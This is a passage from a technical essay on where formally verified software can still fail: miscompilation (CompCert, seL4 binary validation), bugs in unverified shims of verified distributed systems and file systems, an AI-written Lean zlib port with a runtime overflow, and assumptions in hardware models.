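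The set of guards can be incomplete. C's *strict aliasing* rule lets a compiler assume that pointers to incompatible types never refer to the same memory. Sewell, Myreen and Klein reported in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013) that the original seL4 proof did not specifically address this rule. They strengthened the guards, and the existing proof needed almost no changes. The kernel still broke the rule in two places, because it allocates memory itself and so has to change what type of data a region holds. The researchers argued that one case was harmless and showed that the compiler had not exploited the other.

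### Ordinary compilers and heavy testing

The easiest remedy is to use an ordinary compiler and rely on the testing its developers and millions of users have already done. In the classic study of how well this works, from 2011, Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Each generated program finishes by printing a checksum, a single number computed from its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which.

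The method works only if every test program has exactly one correct result. Csmith therefore had to avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, along with 52 kinds of *unspecified* behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several results. It analysed each new fragment of code before keeping it and put checks around arithmetic that might overflow.

Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs their highest priority. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Four bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM appeared even at the lowest optimisation setting, so the traditional precaution of turning optimisation off would not have avoided them.

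Those compilers are long out of date, and their developers fixed most of the reported bugs. The study is better evidence of what testing can miss, since all these compilers already had test suites and many users. Csmith also left parts of the compilers untested, because its programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamically allocated memory.

A verified project can also test its own binary. seL4's developers run hundreds of tests for every code change, according to seL4's overview of its proofs. Such tests can catch a miscompilation that affects common operations but may miss one that affects only rare operations.

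### A compiler proved correct once

CompCert is a C compiler written mostly in Coq, with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's behaviour. If P is the source program and A is the assembly code, the theorem is roughly:

> If CompCert successfully compiles P to A, and P runs without undefined behaviour, then A has the same observable behaviour as P.

Observable behaviour here means the sequence of the program's interactions with the outside world, such as calls to external functions. It does not include running time, so the theorem does not rule out timing leaks. The theorem applies only if compilation succeeds, which is safe because a failed compilation leaves no binary to run.

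Suppose a separate proof has shown that P meets its specification S and never does anything undefined. Then A also meets S, provided that S concerns only observable behaviour and both proofs give C the same meaning. The second condition is easy to overlook and caused trouble for seL4.

The theorem has further conditions. It covers a program's execution starting from `main`, so it does not cover a CompCert-compiled function called by code from another compiler. External functions must follow CompCert's calling convention. The proof also assumes that memory allocation always succeeds. An optimiser could in principle use that assumption to delete a program's check for running out of memory, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation in CompCert that does this.

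Much of CompCert lies outside its proof. Unverified code preprocesses the source text and adds type information before the verified part runs. Afterward, unverified OCaml code expands compound operations, such as copying a block of memory, into real instructions and prints them. A separate assembler and linker then produce the binary. CompCert itself must also be compiled, so its users rely on Coq's extraction and the OCaml compiler.

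The bugs found in CompCert have been in parts the proof doesn't cover. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code, all in the unverified front end. One made it compute `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, though the right side is always 0 or 1. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover the type conversions involved. Two more bugs produced offsets too large for a 16-bit field in a PowerPC instruction. The formal model of the processor had no limit on the offset, but the assembler rejected the code. About six years of processor time spent testing the development version of early 2011 then turned up no wrong code. In the middle stages, where most optimisation happens, the researchers found bugs in every other compiler they tested but none in CompCert.

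Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed CompCert's bug record eleven years later and again found no bugs in the verified parts. Most of the recorded bugs were in the code that expands and prints instructions. The worst involved copying a block of memory. On four processor families, CompCert mishandled cases where the copy used the same register for two purposes, and the resulting program assembled and linked without errors but was wrong.

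Another group of bugs involved the registers that CompCert may overwrite when it expands a compound operation. Its formal model lists these registers, but on three processor families the list was incomplete. The compiler's output was apparently still correct, because CompCert happened never to keep lasting values in the registers missing from the list. These bugs are more worrying for anyone who relies on the theorem, because a developer could have added a common optimisation that did keep values there, completed every proof, and released a compiler that produced wrong code.

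Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs caused by extraction or by the axioms that connect Coq to OCaml, although academics have put much effort into eliminating both. They recommend testing the instruction printer systematically and checking the processor model against real machines, which seems a better use of effort given where the bugs were.

The main drawbacks of a verified compiler are the extra proof work and the slower code it produces. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (Monniaux and Six, 2021) reports that CompCert's inlining step, which replaces a function call with the function's body, takes about 560 lines of code and 2,100 lines of proof. Each new optimisation needs a proof like this, so CompCert has fewer optimisations than GCC. A version of seL4 adapted for CompCert was too slow.

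### What a nuclear supplier still checks

*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the French company Framatome uses CompCert in systems that shut down nuclear reactors, where assurance usually matters more than speed. Engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, such as adders, comparators and switches, and a code generator turns it into C. CompCert compiles the C for ARMv7 processors.

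CompCert's theorem does not cover the code generator, so Framatome wrote a second program to check the generator's output. It checks that every block and connection in the diagram has an exact counterpart in the C code, and that the code contains nothing extra. It also checks that each block runs after the blocks that feed it. If an adder sends its result to a multiplier, for example, the C code must call the adder first. The checker shares no source code with the generator, so a single programming mistake cannot affect both. The build runs CompCert only if the check succeeds.

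Framatome also strictly avoids CompCert's unproved extensions. An earlier nuclear project went further and used a commercial tool, Valex, to compare the finished executable with CompCert's internal version of the assembly code, in case the assembler or linker had introduced an error. Berard and Kreckel write that verified translation will not make comprehensive testing of the finished control system obsolete. They expect the savings to come later, when someone has to justify a small change to a diagram.

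Berard and Kreckel also describe an improvement that reduces the amount of code users have to trust. The diagrams produce long runs of memory copies, the operation behind the silent bug on four processor families. CompCert left the expansion of these copies to unverified code and could not optimise them. In a research version of CompCert, a proved pass breaks large copies into pieces small enough for single instructions, so unverified code only has to print each piece. Together with a step that merges neighbouring copies, this made the input-handling code 1.64 times as fast on average, and sorting the variables raised that to 1.90 times. This is a rare case where a proof made the program faster as well as safer, though Framatome has not yet adopted the change in its product.

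### Checking each binary after compilation

*Translation validation* leaves the compiler unproved and checks its output every time. seL4's developers chose this method over CompCert partly because of CompCert's speed. CompCert's proof also uses a different logic from seL4's, and the seL4 team could not be certain that the two proofs relied on the same interpretation of C. The risk of a mismatch was greatest where a kernel deliberately breaks the C standard to control the hardware.

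The method starts from the same formal version of the C code that the seL4 proof uses. One tool converts it into a graph in which each node performs a calculation, makes a decision or calls a function. Another works backwards from the binary, using a detailed model of the ARM processor, and produces a graph in the same format. A third tries to prove, function by function, that the graphs agree. According to Spinale (2025), in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*, the claim for each function is that if both versions start with equivalent inputs and the same memory, and the C version violates no guard, both must finish with equivalent outputs and the same memory. The existing seL4 proof establishes that the C version violates no guard.

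The tool does most of this comparison with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. Suppose the C code computes `(x + 1) * 3` for an unsigned 32-bit `x`, and the compiled code computes `x + 2*x + 3`. The solver searches for an `x` that makes the two results differ. If it proves that none exists, the two versions give the same result for all 4,294,967,296 inputs.

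Loops need more work because the solver cannot check an unlimited number of iterations. If a loop runs at most a few times, the tool writes out each iteration separately. Otherwise, it looks for a relation between the variables in the two versions and proves by induction that every iteration preserves it. The tool can use guesswork to find this relation because a separate step checks the result.

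Sewell and his co-authors applied the method to binaries from GCC 4.5.1 at two optimisation levels, -O1 and the higher -O2. seL4 usually used -O2, and system calls were 15–20% slower at -O1.

| Result | -O1 | -O2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functions compared | 260 | 225 |
| Proved to match | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Tool gave up | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

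At -O1 the tool covered every function in the earlier seL4 proof. Most of the 26 functions it did not cover operate the hardware directly, and the earlier proof had also left those out. The failures at -O2 mostly occurred because GCC had restructured a loop so heavily that the tool could not match the two versions, and they are not evidence that GCC made mistakes.

A successful check removes the compiler and the linker from the trusted computing base. GCC doesn't even have to follow the C standard, provided that this binary matches the meaning the proof gave to this source. Users have to trust the processor model and the checking tools instead. These tools include two SMT solvers and two proof assistants, according to seL4's explanation of its proofs.

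The method also needs maintenance. Sewell and his co-authors had to adjust the tool each time they changed GCC versions, and they altered some of the kernel's source to suit it. In May 2021, Heiser announced in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* that the result extended to RISC-V, making it the first 64-bit architecture with such a proof. But seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists binary correctness for only one of its nine configurations, a 32-bit ARMv7 kernel for the Sabre Lite board. The entries for RISC-V and for 64-bit ARM and Intel processors do not mention it.

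The likely reason is that the tool has fallen behind. Spinale said in September 2025 that the tool had to catch up with changes to seL4 and GCC, and that a rewrite was under way. The proof checker was complete, but the proof search was not. Support for 64-bit ARM and -O2 was still a goal.

Translation validation takes much less work when the source is simple. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors, small programs that watch an aircraft or rover and respond when something goes wrong. Copilot generates C code without loops or recursion. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, built in just under a year, that proves each generated C program equivalent to its monitor. Trying it on Copilot's own test examples exposed several bugs in the code generator. Some broke memory safety, and one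 gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. The tool examines LLVM's intermediate code, not the final binary, so users still have to trust LLVM's last steps.

### How often has miscompilation harmed verified software?

Compiler errors apparently undermine a proof less often than other faults do. Sewell and his co-authors found no compiler errors in the seL4 binary, only small mismatches over what the C code meant, such as the one about strict aliasing. The seL4 team had encountered compiler defects before, but had avoided them by rearranging code, choosing particular GCC versions and switching off certain options. The project's overview reports no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years. It also reports small defects in every class of unverified code, including assumptions about the compiler.

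In cryptography, too, Kobeissi's five types of failure in libcrux and hpke-rs do not include miscompilation, and Bhargavan attributes the problems in HACL* to specifications and handwritten stubs. A project with limited time should therefore probably review its specification and unproved wrappers before looking for miscompilation by GCC.

This record may be too favorable, because few verified projects check their binaries and a silent miscompilation is easy to mistake for another fault. Yang and colleagues also warn that developers meet compiler bugs quite often when they write kernel code, use unusual compiler options or generate code automatically. These practices are more common in verified projects than in most other software projects.

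Checking the binary is most worthwhile where a single wrong instruction could be disastrous. The result applies only to the build that someone checked. A user who compiles seL4 for the Sabre Lite at -O2 still has the full proof about the C code, but has to trust GCC to have correctly compiled the functions that the tool could not match.

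## What happens where proved code calls unproved code?

A correctly compiled program still has to call unproved code to read files, send packets and read the clock. It may call code written in another language (a *foreign call*), ask the operating system to do something (a system call), or call an ordinary library. The verifier cannot analyse the called code, so a developer writes a contract for it. The verifier checks that the proved code meets the contract's precondition (its `requires` line), then assumes that the postcondition (its `ensures` line) is true.

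### A clock that moves backwards

Here is a small example in the style of Verus, a verifier for Rust. The second function measures how many seconds have passed since `start`.

```rust
#[verifier::external_body]
fn clock_after(start: u64) -> (t: u64)
    ensures t >= start              // assumed, never checked
{ system_clock_seconds() }

fn elapsed(start: u64) -> u64 {
    clock_after(start) - start      // proved never to go below zero
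}
```

A `u64` cannot hold a negative number, so Verus requires a proof that the subtraction never goes below zero. The `ensures` line provides that proof. Suppose the program records a start time of 1,000, and the operating system then corrects its fast clock by setting it back to 990. The subtraction should give −10, but in an ordinary optimised build it wraps around to 2⁶⁴ − 10 seconds, about 585 billion years, and any timeout that depends on `elapsed` expires at once.

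The proof is still valid, but someone who reads only `elapsed` won't see that it assumes the clock never moves backwards. Without the `ensures` line, Verus would have rejected `elapsed`, and the developer would have had to decide what the program should do if the clock moves backwards. It's therefore safest to assume as little as possible about foreign code, even when a stronger assumption would make the proof easier.

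Newer tools work the same way. Slides from June 2026 by Lean's developers describe Anneal, a Google project in which programmers write Lean specifications in Rust comments. For operations that Lean can't analyse, programmers write preconditions and postconditions in a block marked `unsafe(axiom)`, a label that is easy to search for.

Larger systems usually collect their foreign calls in a *shim*, a thin unverified layer that connects the verified code to the operating system, network or disk. The handwritten C stubs of HACL* are one example.

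### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The classic study of bugs in shims is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). In the distributed systems it examines, several servers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers have to agree on the data while messages get lost and machines restart, and the protocols for this are notoriously hard to implement. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, listed what it seemed to assume, and tested those assumptions by interfering with the network and the file system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

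They found 16 bugs:

| System | Protocol | Size | Specification bugs | Tool bugs | Shim bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IronFleet | MultiPaxos | 34,000 lines of Dafny and C# | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | Raft | 54,000 lines of Coq and OCaml | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | Two algorithms for causal consistency | 20,000 lines of Coq and OCaml | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The researchers found all the bugs in specifications, shims and auxiliary tools, which typically came to only a few hundred lines of source code. They found none in the protocol implementations, although they had searched specifically for bugs there.

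One of the simplest bugs was in how Verdi's server received client requests. The server used TCP, which delivers a stream of bytes and doesn't mark where one message ends and the next begins. A program reads from the stream with the system call `recv`, which returns whatever has arrived so far. Verdi's shim treated the result of a single call as a whole request. If only the first 60 bytes of a 100-byte request had arrived, the shim tried to decode those 60 bytes, the decoder threw an exception, and the server crashed. The fix is to buffer the bytes until the whole request has arrived. Short requests on a quiet network probably arrive in one piece nearly every time, so a developer could test this server for a long time without seeing the crash.

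Chapar's duplicated packet did subtler damage. Chapar is a key-value store that promises *causal consistency*, which roughly means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. Fonseca and colleagues broke the promise with three clients, each connected to a different server:

1. Client A sets `key` to "NA" and then to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and responds by setting `key-effect` to "Reply".
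3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update to client C's server.
4. That server applies the old update again, which changes `key` back to "NA".
5. Client C reads "Reply" from `key-effect`, then reads `key` and gets "NA".

Client C therefore has the reply but not the request that caused it. Each update in Chapar carried a record of the earlier updates it depended on, and a server applied it only after applying all of those. But an old update always passes this check, because the server has already applied everything it depends on. The algorithm assumes a reliable network, but Chapar's shim sent its updates by UDP, which may lose, repeat or reorder packets. A lost packet made the receiving server wait forever for the missing update and hold back every later update that depended on it.

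Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their formal model describes. That is correct, but their own shim used a different network from the one in the model.

Several other shim bugs came from similar misunderstandings of the operating system. Verdi separated commands with line breaks but did not distinguish these from line breaks inside a client's data, so a client could insert a second command into the first. When Verdi saved a new snapshot of its data, it erased the old one before the new one was safely on disk, and a crash in between lost both. On restarting, it assumed that no snapshot existed if it failed to open the snapshot file for any reason. A temporary shortage of memory could therefore make a server restart without most of its history.

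The closest the study came to finding a bug in proved code was a stack overflow. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader built a list of the missing entries with a function that calls itself once per entry. Coq had generated this function from verified code. In Coq a function can call itself any number of times, but a real program records each unfinished call in a limited area of memory called the stack. The leader ran out of stack and crashed. The lagging server could then crash the next leader in the same way, and eventually bring down the whole system.

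### Bugs in the specifications and the tools

The five remaining bugs did not make any server misbehave, but they could have let a faulty one pass verification.

IronFleet's servers recognised repeated requests and carried out each request only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not regard this as a bug, because on their reading the promised guarantee does not cover repeated requests, and they added a comment to the source code to make that clear. On either reading, a programmer who builds a payment service on such a library needs to know whether it might carry out a payment twice. The other specification bug was a check in one of Chapar's example clients that tested the wrong variable and so always succeeded.

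Two of the tool bugs together let any program pass verification, including one that asserted `false`. IronFleet's download included a copy of Z3, the solver that does most of the proving, with libraries for the wrong type of processor, so Z3 crashed on starting. The build tool read the first line of output, which listed no errors, and stopped before the line that reported the crash. It then reported that the program had passed, and it built the binary. The third tool bug caused the verifier to report files as verified when a user interrupted it partway through.

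### How much were the protocol proofs worth?

Finding no protocol bugs in eight months of searching is impressive, but three prototypes are a small sample. For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used distributed systems without such proofs and found 12 protocol bugs among roughly 550 reports, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

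More recent testing supports the same conclusion. Lim and colleagues at Antithesis, a software-testing company, reported in July 2026 that they had found bugs in every Raft implementation they tested, including HashiCorp Raft, which several popular infrastructure tools use. Raft has a formal specification and a machine-checked proof, but programmers normally turn the specification into code by hand.

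Raft's servers elect a leader for each numbered term, and the protocol assumes that a server finishes handling one message before it starts on another. HashiCorp's programmers handled heartbeats, the short messages a leader sends to show that it is still running, on a separate thread. This can go wrong when the leader of term 5 is preparing a log entry and a heartbeat arrives from the newly elected leader of term 6. If the heartbeat changes the stored term number to 6 before the old leader labels its entry, the old leader labels the entry "term 6" and sends it out. The real leader of term 6 may send a different entry for the same position. Some servers then apply one entry and some the other, so their data differ.

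A proof about the program's code should expose this kind of mistake, but a proof about the specification cannot. The comparison is slightly unfair to HashiCorp, though, because none of the three verified systems used several threads at once, so none attempted the optimisation that led to HashiCorp's mistake.

### A verified file system that lost data

FSCQ is a file system with a machine-checked proof that it recovers correctly from crashes. Its developers wrote and proved it in Coq, which translates it into Haskell, and another layer connects the Haskell program to Linux. In 2018 researchers ran 300 short tests on it, each a few file operations followed by a simulated crash. One test wrote the first 4 kilobytes of a file and saved them to disk, then wrote another 4 kilobytes and called `fdatasync`, which is supposed to return only when a file's data are safely stored. After the crash, only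 the first 4 of the expected 8 kilobytes were there.

The researchers traced FSCQ's loss of data in a crash to an optimisation in the unverified code between Haskell and C. FSCQ's developers acknowledged the bug and patched it. The proof was meant to rule out this kind of loss, and users would have had no reason to suspect it.

MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, mentions other bugs in FSCQ's Haskell shim, including a call to the wrong proved function. In such a case, the proof of each function can be correct and the program can still do the wrong thing. Kim et al. (2020) later tested FSCQ and Yxv6, another verified file system, with a fuzzer called Hydra. They found three more cases where a crash left the files in a state that should have been impossible, one in FSCQ and two in Yxv6. The shortest test case needed only two system calls. A failure in these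 tests shows that a user could lose data, but Hydra tests a file system from the outside, so the failure doesn't reveal whether the shim, the specification or the environment model was at fault.

### lean-zip: AI on both sides

In a more recent case, AI wrote the program, proved it and attacked it. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, converted the compression library zlib into Lean with very little human guidance. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, lean-zip, which passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved several theorems about it. With shortened names, the main one is:

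```lean
theorem round_trip (data) (level) (h : data.size < 1024^3) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The theorem guarantees that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data, at every compression level. According to de Moura, the size limit is only an artifact of the proof. It bounds the "fuel", a step counter that ensures a function eventually stops. He expected such limits to disappear as AI improved. By June the fixed limit was gone. In the version on Lean's slides, the caller chooses a maximum output size, and the theorem holds for any data that fit within it.

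The theorem is weaker than it looks, because these two functions satisfy it too:

```lean
def compress (data) (level) := data
def decompress (data) := .ok data
```

The round-trip theorem would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that return their input unchanged, so it doesn't establish that lean-zip's output is any smaller than its input or that another program could read it. For that, a user has to rely on lean-zip's other theorems and the tests it passed. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, not files that attackers create by other means.

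In April the blogger behind kirancodes.me set another Claude agent to find bugs in lean-zip. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, in case an agent that knew about the proofs gave up too early, and removed the optional link to the original C library. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, and they ran the program 105,823,818 times in total. They tested six parts of the library, including its handling of ZIP and tar archives, while other tools checked for memory errors. The agent also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib.

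Fuzzing found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is a very good result, since the original zlib, written in C, has had many. But much of the credit probably belongs to the Lean language. Lean normally prevents a program from reading outside an array even if nobody has proved anything about the program, and the round-trip theorem does not apply to malformed files. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, also credited Lean's type system. Measuring how much the proofs contributed would require fuzzing a comparable Lean program without them.

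A ZIP file records the compressed size of each file inside it. lean-zip's archive parser, the part that reads ZIP files, passed this number to Lean's runtime as the number of bytes to read, without first checking whether the archive was that long. A 156-byte archive could therefore list a size of several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. The runtime then tried to reserve that much memory, and the program stopped with an out-of-memory error. The standard `unzip` program compares the recorded size with the real one and rejects the file. No theorems had been proved about lean-zip's parser, so the crash did not contradict any proof.

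An even larger number did something worse. To store n bytes, Lean's runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory, of which the first 24 hold information about the array. It calculates the sum in 64 bits, so a result of 2⁶⁴ or more wraps around. The largest size that a ZIP file can record is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and for that size

> 24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23.

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes, one fewer than it needed for the array's description. It then called the operating system's C library to copy up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from the file into the space after that description. Everything copied was written past the end of the reserved memory. This is a heap buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program.

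Only the 24 largest values of n wrap around. Other very large values cause the out-of-memory error instead, so both attacks on lean-zip depended on the same missing check in the parser. But the runtime bug was in C++ code that every Lean program uses to create a byte array. The function that supplies random bytes had the same flaw.

### Did Lean prove "this program" correct?

Programmers objected to the post's title, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, because the fuzzing had not refuted any proved statement. No input made lean-zip compress data and then decompress it into something different. Repairing the runtime and the parser will not change the theorem or its proof. The faulty runtime is separate from the kernel that checks Lean's proofs, so the bug gave no reason to doubt other theorems.

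They were right about the title, because Lean had proved statements about certain functions, not about a program. The post also calls the stripped copy of lean-zip purely verified code, which is wrong if the copy included a parser with no theorems.

But it was right to test the whole library, because that is what people install. If a 156-byte file crashes a user's server, the harm is the same whether or not the faulty module had theorems. De Moura did not promise that the implementation had no bugs at all when he announced lean-zip, although the post interpreted the announcement that way. He described the round-trip theorem accurately and listed parsers and runtimes among the software that still needs verifying. However, he also wrote that AI can already convert production software to a verified form, and it would be natural to assume that this included the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP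 files. Stating that the compression functions have proofs and the archive reader has none would have prevented the argument.

### Checking the contract while the program runs

The most direct remedy for a doubtful contract is to check it during each call. The clock example needs only one extra line:

```rust
fn clock_after(start: u64) -> (t: u64)
    ensures t >= start              // now proved
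{
    let t = system_clock_seconds(); // no assumption about t
    if t < start { start } else { t }
}
```

Verus can now prove the `ensures` line whatever the clock does, so the developer no longer has to assume it. If the clock moves backwards, the program measures an elapsed time of zero, an error of a few seconds that most programs can tolerate.

Lean's developers repaired the runtime in a similar way. Version 4.29.1, released on April 14, added checks on the arithmetic wherever the runtime reserves memory (Lean 2026, release notes for 4.29.1). The malicious size now causes an out-of-memory error, and any similar undiscovered overflow should crash the program rather than corrupt its memory. Version 4.28.1 includes the same change for people who had not yet upgraded (Lean 2026, release notes for 4.28.1).

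A crash is much better than corrupted memory, but it is still a failure. In the study of distributed systems, nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang, and people mainly build such systems to keep a service running. Some contracts are also impractical to check, such as the assumption that data is stored on disk after a flush.

### Fuzzing the boundary

Testers can also check the contracts before release. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit called PK that tests only the unverified parts of a system and their connections to the proved code. For Verdi, they wrote three small programs that use the shim without any of the verified code. These check whether messages arrive intact, both between servers and between clients and servers, and whether the log survives a restart. While they run, PK intercepts their system calls and simulates the worst behavior the operating system's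 rules permit. It repeats and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes partway through, and returns errors when nothing has failed.

Testing a shim against its contract takes less work than fuzzing a whole system, because the shim is small and the contract defines what counts as a failure. This is only possible if someone has written the contract down.

PK tests specifications by disabling random pieces of the implementation and rerunning the verifier. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing something. PK needed on average between 18 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover IronFleet's problem with repeated requests, depending on which function the researchers set it to alter. PK tests the verification tools by giving them programs and conditions that should make verification fail.

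PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, the check that always succeeds and the false report after an interruption. The researchers built PK after they had found most of these bugs, so this result is weak evidence of how many unknown bugs it would catch in a new system. The methods also work well on other systems, and fuzzing FSCQ and lean-zip found serious bugs in a similar way.

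### Moving the parser inside the proof

The third option is to prove more of the code. Five of the eleven shim bugs involved communication, and Fonseca and colleagues estimate that proving the communication code would have prevented about half the total. IronFleet offers some support for this, since it had the fewest unverified components of the three systems and no shim bugs. Its developers had proved, for example, that every message fits into a UDP packet, whereas Verdi's servers failed when a message was too large.

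Parsers seem a particularly good place to start, since they are the first code to handle whatever an attacker sends. A full proof would need a formal description of the ZIP format, which is a lot of work. A much smaller theorem would have stopped both attacks on lean-zip:

> The parser never asks to read more bytes than remain in the file.

To prove it, a developer would have to add the missing comparison with the file's length. The program would have to get that length from the operating system through another foreign call, whose contract would also be assumed. MIT's notes recommend placing the boundary at a narrow interface where the assumptions are simple, and "this call returns the length of the file" is about as simple as an assumption can be. It is also easier to test than the assumption lean-zip's parser had relied on, that an archive states its own size correctly.

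## What does the proof take for granted about the machine?

A parser can rely on a file length only if the processor carries out the parser's instructions correctly and memory keeps what the program stored there. A proof about software represents the processor and memory with a *hardware model*, the part of the environment model that describes the machine beneath the operating system.

### Inside a hardware model

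A minimal hardware model has a state and a set of rules. The state consists of the registers (the few dozen values a processor works on directly), the contents of memory, and the address of the next instruction. Each instruction has a rule that gives the state after it. On a 64-bit RISC-V processor, the rule for `add x3, x1, x2` is roughly:

> x3 becomes (x1 + x2) mod 2⁶⁴, the next-instruction address goes up by 4, and nothing else changes.

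Simple models leave out much of what changes in a real machine when an instruction runs. The instruction may displace something from a cache, it draws current and warms the chip, and other cores and devices may be writing to memory at the same time. Leaving this out is usually reasonable for an ordinary program, because chip designers try hard to make caches invisible to software except in their effect on speed.

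Some projects model only the instructions they need. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* describes axioms for processor-specific instructions, carefully transcribed from the chip vendors' reference documents. A transcription error would undermine the proof as much as a faulty chip would, and the mistaken x·x in libcrux's definition of multiplication shows that people make such errors.

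A kernel is harder to model because it manages the caches, address translation and devices that simple models omit.

### Four ways to break seL4 without touching its C code

The proof of seL4's C code assumes that the kernel's assembly code is correct. When a program makes a system call, assembly instructions save its registers before the C code runs and restore them afterwards. If an instruction restored a register from the wrong place, the program could resume with a value that belonged to another program. The C proof would still be valid, but the system would not behave correctly or keep data confidential.

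The proof assumes that the boot code leaves the kernel's data in a consistent state, and shows that each system call then keeps them consistent. If the boot code listed a page of memory as free while the kernel was still using it, the kernel could later give that page to a program. The theorem would not apply, because its starting condition was never true. seL4's developers once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to an executable specification, but the current proof starts after booting.

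seL4's proof does not model the TLB, a small buffer where the processor keeps recent translations of virtual addresses into physical ones. The proof assumes that the kernel's assembly code removes old entries from the TLB when necessary, and that doing so has no other effect on the kernel's behavior. Suppose the kernel takes a page of memory from program A and gives it to program B. The kernel updates the page tables, which the processor uses to translate addresses, but the TLB may still hold A's old translation. Until the kernel removes that entry, A can read and overwrite B's data.

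Network cards and disk controllers often use direct memory access (DMA) to write incoming data straight into memory, because copying it through the processor would be slow. On seL4, the driver for such a device can be an ordinary program. Suppose the kernel occupies the first megabyte of memory, and a buggy driver sets the network card to put the next packet at address 4,096. The card then writes the packet over part of the kernel. The page tables don't prevent this, since they restrict only the processor's accesses. If the overwritten bytes were code, the kernel may execute instructions from the packet when it handles the next system call.

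The proof's model assumes that only the processor changes memory. Even if every line of the kernel is proved, the theorem doesn't cover a run in which a network card writes to memory directly (direct memory access, or DMA). Many machines have an IOMMU, a unit that checks the addresses devices use, but somebody has to configure it correctly. Otherwise, according to seL4's developers, anyone relying on the proof must also verify the drivers of DMA devices. Some drivers without DMA need attention too, because on certain architectures writing to a read-only device register can halt the whole system.

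Deployed software often runs on a platform that is not fully verified. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a verified access-control component that relies on seL4 to isolate it. The paper lists unverified boot code, device drivers and platform code among its assumptions, and states that the deployed version is not the fully verified seL4 configuration.

### Bringing the hardware into the proof

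seL4's developers think it possible in theory to eliminate all these assumptions about low-level code, and that the main difficulty is combining the necessary proofs in one framework. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6*, came much closer to this. They verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. AI agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of definitions and proofs for it in 102 days, under close direction.

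Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem starts at power-on, with memory holding the exact bytes of the compiled kernel. It therefore covers the boot code, the assembly code, the TLB and a disk controller that uses DMA, and nobody has to trust the compiler. The processor model, written in a language called Sail, comes from RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V instruction set. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, the disk, the serial ports, the interrupt controller and power failures.

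The added detail exposed bugs that a simpler model would have hidden. RISC-V allows a processor to keep old instructions in its instruction cache after the memory behind them has changed. When xv6 loaded a new program into a page that had held another program's code, the processor could have run the old program's instructions. The fix was a single `fence.i` instruction before the kernel switches to the new program.

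Another bug came from testing on only one machine. Each page-table entry has two bits that record whether a program has used or changed the page. A RISC-V chip can update these bits itself or interrupt the kernel so that the kernel updates them. According to the RISC-V specification, chips start with automatic updates off, and the kernel has to turn them on. QEMU, the emulator that xv6's developers used for testing, starts with them on. xv6 never turned them on, and it would not have handled the resulting interrupts on a chip that follows the specification.

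The official processor model also had a bug, in how it updated the same two bits:

1. Core 1 reads a valid page-table entry and prepares to mark the page as used.
2. Core 2 clears the entry, because the kernel is about to reuse the page.
3. Core 1 writes the whole old entry back with the "used" bit set, and the mapping is valid again.

On such a machine, a program could regain access to memory that the kernel had taken away. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the problem because they could not complete a proof about the page tables. The model's maintainers agreed that the issue was real. In the repaired version, the core checks and updates the entry in one indivisible step.

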